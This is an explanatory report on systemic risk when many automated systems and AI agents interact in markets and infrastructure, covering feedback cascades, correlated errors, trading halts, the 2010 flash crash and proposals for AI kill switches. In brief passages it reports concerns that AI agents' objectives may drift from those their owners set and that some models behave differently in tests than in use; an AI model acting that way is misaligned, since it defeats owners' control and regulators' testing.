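# Reducing systemic risk when many AI systems interact in economic infrastructure

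## How automated systems that each work well can fail together

Economic infrastructure is the markets, payment systems, power grids and computer networks that the rest of the economy runs on. Automated systems now do much of the work in all of these, and they react to one another. A trading program responds to prices that other programs have just moved. Home batteries on the same tariff all start charging when power becomes cheap. Systemic risk is the risk that trouble in one part of a system spreads until the system stops providing a service the economy depends on. For finance, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) lists those services as payments, borrowing, saving, investing and insurance.

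The term "systemic risk" began in finance, where it means the possible collapse of an entire financial system or market. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, extend it to any failure that could harm a large part of society. They also point out that a system can behave badly even when every component behaves well, so one has to judge the whole separately, against its own purpose. For example, a program that sells shares to cap one fund's losses works as intended. But if a thousand funds run such programs and all of them sell in the same minute, buyers run out and the market loses liquidity, meaning that holders can no longer easily sell an asset without moving its price.

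An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as trades or payments, to reach a goal. Most field evidence on joint failure comes from simpler automation that follows fixed rules, so its relevance today depends on how far AI agents have replaced that automation.

### Where AI agents act today

AI agents in finance mostly advise. In *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mainly for lower-risk tasks such as research (Breeden, 2026). In online shopping and payments, agents made recommendations and people completed the purchase. She added that trading firms' use of AI could change quickly.

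Figures from the autumn suggest it has not changed much yet. The Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises the conduct of UK financial firms, published a survey on 26 October 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that 80% of respondents use AI agents and 2% use broadly autonomous ones. Fewer than 10% expected agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers, even counting planned deployments. The sample is small, so 2% is about two firms. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the detailed findings rest on 105 full responses and describe the participating firms, not the sector.

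JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on the Financial Times of 13 November. The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* reports that Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, cited a survey in which 5% of asset managers gave AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades, a figure that includes firms whose AI only recommends. In Hong Kong, 30% of the firms in a regulator's survey of July and August 2026 used agentic AI and another 25% were piloting it. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業* lists the main uses as data retrieval, drafting, software development and office workflows, along with some trading-related activities.

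Other surveys give far higher numbers. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, found in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave the agents autonomy, according to the trade news site CIO Dive. That is about 58% of all the firms, compared with 2% in the UK survey. Different definitions of autonomy probably explain most of the gap, since an agent that files a support ticket without asking has some autonomy but not broad autonomy.

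The number of firms using agents is only a rough guide to systemic risk, because the risk depends on how much trading or paying the agents do. In the UK survey, the ten respondents with the most AI accounted for 62% of the AI systems that firms rated as highly material. One large dealer that handed its orders to agents would affect that risk more than fifty small firms that did the same.

Agents outside the financial system can also act on it. EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), a consultancy's survey of 1,754 business and government leaders, found that 21% of organisations let agents initiate financial transactions. A bank that tightly restricts its own agents may still have to deal with its customers' agents. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in November that legitimate agents acting for retail customers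 could speed up a bank run and overwhelm the usual safeguards, as CNA reports in *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*.

There is less evidence about AI agents outside finance. Darius and colleagues describe how trading agents might herd, collude or make prices erratic in a smart grid, a power network whose producers and consumers adjust automatically, but these scenarios are hypothetical. The evidence from power grids and computer networks comes from decades of experience with simpler controllers that react to one another.

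How quickly agents will gain authority is uncertain. In *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, Gong (2026) expects "bounded autonomy" in the near term, with agents working as supervised assistants and tightly constrained execution tools. Gong also argues that the systemic effect depends less on how intelligent the models are than on how firms distribute, connect and govern them. This claim comes from a theoretical model, and Gong says the paper's data do not validate the full model. The FCA's *The Mills Review* raises the concern that as AI moves from recommending to acting, the risk shifts from harm inside one firm towards harm across the system.

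### Three routes to joint failure

Herding is when many participants take the same action at about the same time, either because they imitate one another or because they respond alike to one signal. For example, a hundred trading agents can read the same headline as bad news and sell in the same second. Herding is more likely in a monoculture, which is a population of systems that share a model, data or a supplier, so that their errors coincide. The agents need not communicate or even have any information about one another. Breeden raises this kind of concern about trading, and she thinks the danger is greater if agents' objectives drift away from the ones their owners gave them.

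Automated systems can also trigger each other's reactions. A falling price triggers an automatic sale, which lowers the price further and triggers the next sale. Automated selling of this sort deepened the flash crash of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within the hour. This can happen even when the systems are different, as long as each responds to something that the others' responses change.

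In practice, herding often starts a process that feedback then continues. The Bank of England describes hedge funds that use borrowed money to pursue similar strategies in several countries' government bonds. Its market contacts suggested in 2026 that some of these funds sold French bonds to reduce their borrowing and so helped push French yields up. The spillover to other markets, including UK government bonds, was limited, which shows that herding and feedback do not always end in a crash.

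Systems that never react to one another can still fail together if they depend on the same supplier. When a cloud provider goes down, every bank that rents its computers stops at once. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike stopped firms in many industries in this way. Milliken and Seers, in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, report that the Bank saw the same risk in more recent outages at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services. In the UK survey, the three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of the supplier relationships firms reported, and the three largest sellers of access to AI models for 54%. Firms can also lose access to a supplier for non-technical reasons. Lagarde described how a US export-control directive in June led one AI company to suspend access to two advanced models, abruptly cutting off European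 users. Access to one of the models returned weeks later.

### How reactions multiply a shock

The feedback gain, written g, is the further disturbance that automated reactions add for each unit of disturbance. Suppose some piece of news lowers a price by s. Automated systems sell in response and push the price down by a further g × s. They respond to that fall as well, which adds g × g × s, and so on. The total fall is

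s + gs + g²s + g³s + … = s / (1 − g), for any g below 1.

If each round of a cascade is g times the size of the one before, an initial fall of 1% grows to a total of 2% at g = 0.5 (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) and 10% at g = 0.9. At g = 1 or above, the rounds don't shrink, so the cascade continues until something from outside stops it.

The total fall rises more steeply as g approaches 1. A rise in g from 0.5 to 0.55 takes the total fall from 2% to about 2.2%, while a rise from 0.9 to 0.95 takes it from 10% to 20%. A market can therefore add more and more automation with little visible effect, then behave quite differently after a small further addition.

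Systems that each pass their own tests can still fail together. For example, a hundred firms might run similar loss-limiting programs, with each firm's selling lowering the price by a further 0.009% for every 1% it has already fallen. No firm would notice its own effect, and a test of any one program would find nothing wrong. Together, the hundred firms would add a further 0.9% fall for every 1% fall, a feedback gain of 0.9, so an initial 1% fall would grow to 10%. If five more firms adopted the program, the gain would reach 0.945 and the same initial fall would grow to about 18%.

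The number of rounds also matters because it affects how much time there is to intervene. The fall reaches nine-tenths of its final size after three rounds of reaction at g = 0.5, and after 21 rounds at g = 0.9. If people make the decisions and each round takes ten minutes, 21 rounds last three and a half hours. If each round takes a tenth of a second, they last about two seconds, and only another automatic system could intervene in time.

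Nagaraj and Lee (2026), Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, derive a similar multiplier in a different way in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They treat total harm as a fixed point, a level that already includes every agent's response to it. In the price example this means solving x = s + gx, which again gives s / (1 − g). A single gain is too crude for agents that differ in how strongly they respond and to whom, so for these they use a Hawkes process, a model in which each event raises the chance of further events. In that model, the critical value applies to the spectral radius of the table of how strongly each agent's actions trigger those of others. This number measures how fast a disturbance grows as it passes through the network.

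The simple formula assumes that g is constant, but in real markets it can rise or fall. Bargain-hunters who buy after prices fall lower it. Lenders who demand repayment once losses pass a threshold raise it, so g may be close to zero for small falls and above 1 for large ones. An estimate from calm days could then be far too low. Nagaraj and Lee add that agents may defer to one another more under stress, which would make the multiplier grow just when the shock arrives. The formula is perhaps most useful for explaining why small changes can have large effects, and it will not predict the size of any particular crash.

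### Why more agents do not average out a shared error

One might hope that a large population of agents is safe because individual mistakes cancel out. They do cancel, if they are independent. Let N agents each estimate the value of the same bond, let each agent's error have standard deviation σ (a measure of its typical size), and let ρ be the correlation between any two agents' errors. The variance of the average error adds up N variances and N(N − 1) covariances and divides by N²:

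(Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²) / N² = σ²(1/N + (1 − 1/N)ρ).

With 100 agents and ρ = 0, the standard deviation of the average is 0.10σ, so averaging removes nine-tenths of the typical error. With ρ = 0.3, it is about 0.55σ, roughly what three independent agents would give. Increasing the number of agents to 10,000 leaves it at about 0.55σ, because adding agents does not reduce the error they share. Lowering the correlation to 0.1 reduces the standard deviation for 100 agents to 0.33σ.

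Feedback then multiplies the remaining error. If the average error moves the price and the gain is 0.5, the hundred independent agents produce a typical disturbance of 0.2σ, while the hundred correlated agents produce one of 1.1σ, more than a single agent's error.

Nagaraj and Lee study agents that share a foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which firms build their own applications. They prove that expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, cannot fall below a certain level however many agents join. They conclude that authorities should act in advance to limit shared dependence on any one model.

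The result is mathematically sound, but how much it matters depends on ρ, and evidence on ρ is lacking. Nagaraj and Lee chose their numbers for illustration and call calibration to real data the central open problem. Firms that use the same model may make quite different errors if their data, instructions and risk limits differ, and firms that use rival models may make the same error if both models learned from the same material. Firms are also poorly placed to find out whether they share errors. In the UK survey, 77% relied on deep technical understanding for AI systems they had built themselves, but only 24% did for systems they had bought. Using varied systems would not fully solve the problem either, since Darius and colleagues describe a smart-grid pattern in which prices become chaotic among agents that differ from each other.

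### What the measures change

Measures against joint failure come from fields that rarely draw on one another's work, and the same term can mean different things in different fields. It therefore helps to sort the measures by what they change.

| What the measure does | Examples | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Stop activity | A trading halt, often called a market circuit breaker: an automatic pause when a price moves past a set limit. A kill switch: a means of stopping all activity of one system or firm at once. A software circuit breaker: code that stops sending requests to a failing service | Cuts the chain of reactions short |
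| Slow it | A deliberate delay before an order reaches the market | Lengthens each round, which leaves time for other responses |
| Limit each participant | A pre-trade control: an automatic check that blocks an order above a limit before it reaches the market | Shrinks the first shock and each firm's share of the gain |
| Change the rules of exchange | A batch auction: a market that collects orders for a short interval and executes them together at one price. Rules on how algorithms set prices | Alters how one participant's action affects the others |
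| Spread responses out | A randomised delay: a random wait added to each device's response. Congestion control, which makes computers send less data when a network fills up | Keeps similar reactions from landing at the same instant |
| Bind participants | A commitment mechanism: an arrangement in which participants bind themselves in advance not to withdraw or defect | Removes the reason to rush for the exit first |
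| Watch | Incident reporting. Oversight of critical third parties: outside suppliers whose failure would disrupt many firms at once | Changes nothing directly, but informs the other measures |

The groups overlap. A batch auction both slows trading and changes its rules, and a cap on how many firms may depend on one AI model restricts the population more than it restricts any single participant. Breeden raises the option of writing public policy aims into agents' goals, which is also hard to place in one group. She presents this and market-wide equivalents of circuit breakers and kill switches as research questions, not settled proposals.

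In the feedback formula with g = 0.9, a halt after three rounds of reaction limits the fall from a 1% shock to about 3.4%, compared with 10% for the full cascade. But if the same systems restart with the same rules and the same amount left to sell, the remaining rounds resume. A halt has a lasting benefit only if something changes during the pause, such as buyers arriving or firms correcting a faulty program.

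Nagaraj and Lee are more sceptical of halting and monitoring agents. In their model, only prevention beforehand changes the chance of an irreversible systemic event, and monitoring or intervening while the agents are running has no effect on it. This result depends largely on the assumption that review cannot catch the irreversible action before it happens. That seems reasonable for a transfer that nobody can recall, but less so for a price cascade, which unfolds over many rounds and may partly reverse. Their argument therefore does not count equally against every halt, but it is a reason to check whether the harm each measure addresses can be undone.

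### What counts as evidence that a measure works

Researchers cannot directly observe whether a measure such as a trading halt prevented a crash, because nobody can rerun the same day without the measure. They have four main ways to estimate what would have happened.

A natural experiment usually gives the strongest evidence of a rule's effect. It occurs when a rule applies to some participants and not others for reasons unrelated to how risky they are, for example when an exchange introduces a delay for one group of shares before the rest. The shares not yet subject to the delay then indicate what would have happened to the first group without it. A before-and-after comparison is weaker because other things change over the same period, so a calm year after a new rule may not be due to the rule.

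Incident reports can reconstruct a failure second by second and show which controls acted, so they are good evidence about how systems fail. They are poor evidence about how often systems fail, because investigators seldom study failures that a control caught early. Records of near misses would fill part of this gap. The FCA has said that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses, according to The Legal 500. These records would also need careful interpretation. In EY's survey, 99% of organisations reported at least one problem or near miss with an AI agent in the past year, but the survey did not measure severity. Among organisations able to monitor agents, detect their errors and recover from them, 77% stopped every wrong action before it took effect, compared with 62% of the others. EY notes that this is a correlation. Better-run firms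 may have both better controls and fewer serious errors.

In a simulation, a researcher can send the same shock through the same artificial market with and without a trading halt and compare the outcomes. The Bank of England has run exercises in which market participants respond over several rounds as they learn what the others have done. Breeden describes work with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank to find out which features of AI agents drive herding. The weakness of simulations is that the simulated participants may not behave like real ones. AI agents add a further difficulty because, as Breeden also mentions, some models behave differently in tests than they do in use.

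The rarity of crashes makes it harder to tell whether a safeguard works. Suppose that a certain kind of crash happens at random, once a decade on average. Even if a new safeguard did nothing, there would be about a 37% chance of seeing no crash in the ten years after regulators introduced it. That chance would fall to 5% only over thirty years, and by then the market would have changed too much for a useful comparison. Researchers therefore study milder and more common events, such as the size of price swings around a halt or the cost of trading under a delay. These studies are informative, but a measure that calms the market on ordinary days may not work in a severe crash.

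Comparing days when a safeguard acted with days when it did not is usually misleading. Trading halts, for example, occur on bad days, so days with halts will look worse whatever effect the halts have. Traders who expect a halt may also sell before it begins, and a study of only what happened afterward would miss the harm from that early selling.

Evidence from older automation applies only partly to AI agents. The mechanisms are the same, because the calculations above hold for any system that reacts, but the values of g and ρ may differ. An engineer can read a fixed-rule program and work out when it will sell, but has to estimate this from tests for an AI agent. When a supplier updates its model, the conditions under which agents sell can change at many firms on the same day.

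## Trading halts in stock markets

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell by 22.6%. A presidential task force concluded that markets under that much pressure stop anyway, because systems fail and liquidity runs out, and that exchanges would do better to plan the halt in advance. US exchanges introduced market-wide trading halts in 1988 and have changed the trigger thresholds several times since, usually in response to a recent crisis.

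### How the US halts work

The current market-wide rules date from 2012. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges wrote with advisers from six trading and investment firms, describes the procedure:

1. Before the market opens, a central data system works out the levels at which the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, would be 7%, 13% and 20% below its previous close.
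2. From 9:30 a.m. the system receives a new value of the index every second and compares it with those levels.
3. If the index has fallen by 7%, the system alerts the exchanges, which stop trading in all shares, and in options on them, for 15 minutes.
4. Each share then restarts with an auction on its main exchange, which matches the waiting orders at a single price.
5. A fall of 13% brings another 15-minute halt, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the rest of the day.

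The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day, and neither applies between 3:25 p.m. and the 4:00 p.m. close. The 20% rule applies all day.

A separate system, called limit up-limit down, covers individual shares. It sets a band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes, and no exchange may execute a trade outside the band. The width depends on the share:

| Type of share or fund | Band above and below the recent average |
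|---|---|
| In the S&P 500 or Russell 1000 index, or a heavily traded fund, priced above $3 | 5% |
| Any other, priced above $3 | 10% |
| Any, priced from $0.75 to $3 | 20% |
| Any, priced below $0.75 | 75% or $0.15, whichever is smaller |

For example, if a large company's shares have averaged $100, they can trade between $95 and $105. If the cheapest offer drops to $95 and buyers do not take all the shares offered at that price within 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes and then restarts with an auction. In the last 25 minutes of the day, the bands double in width for the most heavily traded group and for shares priced at $3 or less.

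The single-stock bands move with the price, so a share that lost 4% every five minutes could stay inside a 5% band all day. The market-wide halt depends on the fall from the previous close, so a slow decline can trigger it as well as a sudden one.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. E-Minis are futures, contracts to buy or sell at a later date, and their price follows the S&P 500. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the US futures and securities regulators, is the official reconstruction. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary of the report.

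The company used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. In a sale of similar size within the previous year, the company had combined manual trading with programs that considered price, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. This time the whole order took about 20 minutes.

Buyers were already scarce because of worries about European government debt. The value of waiting orders to buy E-Minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold positions for long, bought many of the first contracts and then began to resell them. They also traded heavily with one another, which raised the volume. The fund company's program responded to the higher volume by selling faster, creating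 a feedback loop between the programs.

The E-Mini lost about 3% in four minutes. In the next 15 seconds, high-frequency traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings, and the price fell another 1.7%. Waiting buy orders shrank to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning level.

At 2:45:28 an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. The CFTC and SEC staffs found that selling pressure eased a little during the pause and that more buyers appeared. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and soon began to rise, even though the fund company's program kept selling. The program had sold only about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, so it sold more than half of its order after the pause, mostly into a rising market.

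The trouble in individual shares got worse after the E-Mini had begun to recover. Many firms' trading programs had paused automatically because prices had moved too far, and staff had to work out whether the data were correct, whether exchanges would cancel trades, and whether there had been a disaster they had not heard about. A significant number of firms withdrew from the market completely. Sell orders kept arriving, and some could be filled only at placeholder quotes that nobody had expected to use. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices that differed by at least 60% from those a few minutes earlier, some at a penny and others at $100,000. The exchanges cancelled these trades after the close.

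When one firm pauses its trading, it protects itself but stops buying from everyone else. A market-wide halt stops the sellers too. In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, the market-wide halt was not triggered because it required a 10% fall in the Dow, which fell about 9%. Even a 10% fall would not have triggered it that late in the day, because the rule did not apply after 2:30 p.m.

The recovery is good evidence that a very short pause need not make a panic worse, but weaker evidence that the pause caused the recovery. Prices had fallen over 5% in less than five minutes with no news to explain the drop, so bargain-hunters might have bought anyway. A rule that acts at extreme prices will also often seem to work because such prices often reverse. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee to the two regulators thought the pause had worked well, but warned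 that five seconds could be too short after major news.

The general mechanism of a trading halt probably applies to AI agents better than the five-second length does. A simple program can reset almost at once, but an agent that reads news and reasons before it trades may need more than five seconds to make a single decision, and its owner certainly could not review one in that time.

### A missed trigger and many small halts in 2015

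After the flash crash, regulators introduced five-minute pauses for single shares, which exchanges later replaced with the price bands. *US Equity Market Structure* (Novick, De Jesus and colleagues, 2015) called 24 August 2015 the first real opportunity to judge the reforms. The paper was written for BlackRock, an asset manager that runs exchange-traded funds (funds whose own shares trade on an exchange).

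Prices fell sharply at the open on Monday, August 24. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* gives a total of 1,278 trading halts, of which 1,058 affected 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds. About 80% of all exchange-traded products had no halts, while the rest were halted repeatedly.

Normally a fund's price stays close to the value of the shares it holds, because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. On 24 August they often could not do this. By 9:35 a.m. the New York Stock Exchange had opened only 38% of the S&P 500 companies listed there, so traders lacked current prices on that exchange for much of what the funds held. The late openings cannot explain all of the volatility, because a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 was also very volatile even though all Nasdaq shares had opened on time.

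The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) examined three funds that track the S&P 500. Two of them followed the E-Mini fairly closely, with gaps between buying and selling prices about six times their usual size. The third, BlackRock's iShares fund, was halted twice, and between the halts its gap grew to more than 250 times the average. All three held almost the same shares, so the difference had little to do with what those shares were worth. The halts may have driven traders away, or the fund may have hit its price band because traders had already left. The report describes its analysis as preliminary and does not try to separate these explanations.

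Meanwhile, the market-wide halt did not trigger, apparently because it relied on out-of-date prices. The official index used Friday's closing price for any New York share that had not yet opened on its home exchange. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), whose summary appears in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, reports that the index showed a maximum fall of 5.2%, while actual trades put the value of the same shares about 8% down. Nobody knows whether a 15-minute halt would have helped, since the largest fund was already back above its opening price by 9:40. The lesson applies directly to AI agents, because a trigger needs good data when data are worst.

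### Thresholds that were too close together

China introduced a market-wide trading halt at the start of January 2016. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large mainland companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. The index hit both thresholds on 4 January and again on 7 January, and regulators suspended the rule from 8 January.

The US had a similar experience in 1997. The first US market-wide halt began at 2:36 p.m. on 27 October, when the Dow was down only 4.54%. Trading resumed at 3:06, prices fell further, and a second halt at 3:30 closed the market for the day. According to the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group, the consensus afterwards was that the thresholds had been too low. People also suspected that selling after the first halt was heavier because the next threshold was close and would end trading for the day. The Chinese rule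 also had low thresholds, with the second close to the first and ending trading for the day.

*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, a study of the two days in 2016 when trading was halted, found that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed price adjustment and contributed to volatility. With only two days of data, it is hard to tell whether the rule did harm or the market would have fallen anyway. Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, argues that the 5% threshold was too tight for China because prices there normally move more. Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, reports Chen's view that thresholds should depend on a market's usual volatility. If AI agents made ordinary price swings larger, a threshold that works now would become too tight.

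### The four US halts of March 2020

The 7% halt triggered four times in March 2020, as investors reacted to the COVID-19 pandemic. The 13% and 20% thresholds did not trigger.

| Date | Start of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

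The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. On the three days with early halts, the opening and reopening auctions together handled about as much trading as opening auctions did in January, which suggests that buyers and sellers had not left the market. Quotes also changed less from second to second after trading resumed.

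This last finding is weaker than it looks. The first minutes of trading are usually the most volatile of the day, and three of the halts began within six minutes of the open, so some calming would have happened without them. The group was also made up of the exchanges that run the halts, and firms that trade on those exchanges advised it. Chen, who is more doubtful, saw no obvious signs that the market had stopped working as it approached the threshold and thinks it would probably have been fine without the halts.

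The index fell further after all four halts in 2020. The pandemic was real news, and a halt should not prevent prices from reflecting it, so the further falls do not show that the halts failed. The 2020 halts therefore also provide little evidence about cascades caused mainly by automated systems.

The 2020 halts provide better evidence about coordination. The stock exchanges halted more than 9,000 securities on time, but the CME did not receive the automatic halt messages. It stopped its futures by hand about a minute late, after a call with the stock exchanges, and about 4,400 contracts traded in the gap. Options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that had arrived after the halts began. In October 2020 the CME changed its rules so that stock index futures resume after ten minutes, five minutes before shares do, which gives traders a price to work from before the share auctions. A minute's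 delay mattered little in 2020, but systems that respond in a tenth of a second could react to one another several hundred times in that minute.

### The magnet effect

Traders who expect a halt may sell early to avoid holding shares they cannot sell. Their selling brings the halt closer. Economists call this the magnet effect.

In Avanidhar Subrahmanyam's 1994 model, traders would ideally spread their orders over time, but the risk of a halt leads them to trade sooner. This makes prices swing more and makes them more likely to reach the limit that triggers a halt. He also modelled a main market linked to a smaller one. In that version, some trading moves to the smaller market, and price swings increase there.

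*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) compares the same artificial market with and without a halt. In the model, investors normally adjust their holdings as news arrives. They cannot do so during a halt, so shares become riskier to own, and investors who hold many want to sell some before the halt begins. The price has to fall far enough to attract buyers. As the price nears the threshold that triggers a halt, this selling becomes stronger and volatility rises.

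A simple calculation gives the main idea. Suppose that investors value a share d% less if a halt is about to lock them in, and that each further 1% fall raises the probability of a halt by k. Investors reduce the price in advance by d times the probability of a halt. A 1% fall therefore leads to a further fall of d × k percent, which raises the probability again. In other words, the halt adds dk to the market's feedback gain, and if nothing else amplifies the fall, an initial fall of s grows to

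s / (1 − dk).

Suppose, for illustration, that being locked in costs 2%, and that close to the threshold each 1% fall raises the chance of a halt by 20 percentage points. Then dk is 0.4, and a 1% fall becomes about 1.7%. If other automated reactions already produce a gain of 0.5, the total gain becomes 0.9 and the same 1% fall grows to 10%, compared with 2% without the halt. But if being locked in for 15 minutes costs only 0.1%, dk is 0.02 and the effect is tiny. A threshold that closes the market for the day is therefore probably much more dangerous in this respect than one that pauses it briefly, which fits the experience of 1997 and 2016.

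Trading halts tend to look more favourable in models where some traders know more than others, according to the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy, which cites work by Greenwald and Stein from 1991. Buyers may stay away during a crash because they cannot tell what price their orders will get. A halt followed by an auction lets them see the demand first, so the prospect of a halt could make them more willing to buy.

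Chen and colleagues provide the largest set of data in favour of a magnet effect. They used E-Mini transactions from 2013 to 2020 and measured how far the market was from the next threshold. As the distance shrank, volatility and trading volume rose and large downward moves became more likely. Volatility also rose faster close to the threshold, as their model predicts. But a market near its threshold has just fallen a long way, and volatility tends to be high after a large fall whether or not there is a halt.

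*The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examines a small group of shares that reached their individual price ceilings during a market collapse. On one measure, the pull of the ceiling was six times stronger when the market index was within 3% of triggering a market-wide halt. This suggests that price limits and market-wide halts can reinforce each other, though the sample is small and the size of the effect may depend on the measure used.

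The World Federation of Exchanges examined trades and quotes around the four US halts of 2020 and found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before them. After the halts, returns stabilised and selling pressure eased. The federation's members run the halts, so they have an interest in the result, but the finding conflicts directly with the idea that traders rush to sell as a halt approaches.

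The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group also found no magnet effect at 7% or 13%. It pointed out that the index fell 6.07% on 11 March without going on to 7%, and 12.18% on 16 March without going on to 13%. These near misses show that any magnet effect was not strong enough to cause a halt every time the index came close, but they don't rule one out. The group also argued that prices kept falling after the halts and so had not settled at 7%, but this is little evidence of whether traders had sold early to avoid the halts. Three of the halts came so soon after the open that a magnet effect in shares had hardly any time to develop. Only 18 March, when the index fell for about two hours before the halt, gives a good view of trading as the index approached the threshold.

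More data on market-wide halts will come slowly, because the S&P 500 has fallen 7% or more within a day only 16 times since 1962. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The magnet effect of price limits*, widened the sample to six countries and still had only nine halts, all from March 2020. Halts in single shares are far more common, but Moise (2023) describes the earlier findings on their benefits as conflicting. A useful test might compare similar falls just before and just after 3:25 p.m., when the US 7% halt stops applying, but there have been too few large falls at that time of day.

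The magnet effect is probably real when thresholds are tight or a closure is long, and probably small for a 15-minute halt at 7%. AI agents could make it larger. A fixed-rule program sells before a halt only if someone programmed it to, whereas an agent that learns from past prices might discover that selling early is profitable. Agents could also learn that prices often rebound after halts, and buy. There is no good evidence yet on which behavior would dominate.

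There may be ways to weaken the effect. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a theoretical paper, finds that the effect is weaker when a halt is based on volatility than when it is based on the price level. Chen also thinks regulators should look for more direct evidence of disorderly trading than the price.

### Forced selling in crypto markets in October 2025

Crypto exchanges are a useful comparison because they run day and night, close losing positions automatically and have no common trading halt. On 10 October 2025, crypto prices dropped after President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Exchanges forcibly closed about $19 billion of positions within about a day, according to the data company CoinGlass.

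A trader who deposits $100 can often hold a position of $1,000. If the price falls by nearly 10%, the deposit is almost gone, and the exchange's program automatically sells the position. The sale lowers the price further, which triggers forced sales of other traders' positions. Traders who operate on several exchanges spread the fall from one to another, and no rule halts trading on all of them at once.

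Each large exchange keeps a fund to cover losses that exceed traders' deposits. If the fund cannot cover them, many exchanges use auto-deleveraging, which closes losing positions against winning ones. Several did so on 10 October. Auto-deleveraging can end the forced selling on one exchange because it sends no further sales to the market.

But the backstop also breaks hedges. Suppose a trader owns bitcoin contracts on one exchange and has bet against bitcoin on another, so that the gains and losses cancel out. If the second exchange closes the winning bet to protect itself, the trader is left with only the losing side and may have to sell it, which adds to the selling on the first exchange.

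The episode doesn't prove that a common halt would have reduced the losses, since no comparable day had one. A halt on a single exchange could even have made things worse for its customers by locking them in while prices moved on the others. But the lesson about liquidation rules applies almost unchanged to AI agents. The exchanges set these rules and apply them to every position, so even an agent with excellent judgement would lose its hedge.

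### A market-wide stop for faulty AI models

Breeden has asked whether markets need guardrails that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Members of the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee had already criticised the Bank of England and the FCA in January 2026 for a "wait-and-see approach" to AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. The Bank has not published a design, and experience with trading halts suggests that several parts of one would be difficult.

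Existing halts stop trading automatically when a price crosses a set threshold, so nobody has to make the decision or know why the price moved. A halt aimed at faulty AI would need a diagnosis, which can take much longer than a crash. In 2010, the worst of the fall in E-Mini futures lasted less than five minutes, and regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation, although they have since built a much better audit trail. An exchange can see orders but may not know which model produced them, while the model's supplier may know about a fault but not how much trading depends on the model. It therefore seems more practical for an exchange rule to stop trading automatically, and for regulators to decide afterwards, with advice from the supplier, whether a suspect model can return.

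Choosing a signal to trigger a halt is also hard. A price threshold is simple, but real bad news can trigger it as readily as a fault, and agents can anticipate it. Waiting buy orders might be a better signal. In 2010 they had nearly vanished before the pause, while trading volume made the market look healthier than it was. Exchanges could also look for many agents built on the same model starting to sell at once. Firms would need to label their orders to make this possible, and even then the pattern would not prove a fault, because well-designed agents would also sell together on news like that of March 2020.

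A trading halt could apply to AI agents alone or to everyone. Halting only the agents would remove buyers as well as sellers. Something similar happened in the stock market in 2010, when firms' own trading programs paused while sell orders kept coming. If agents supplied much of the market's liquidity, halting only them could cause the crash it was meant to prevent. A kill switch at one firm carries less of this risk, as long as the firm is not a large part of the market.

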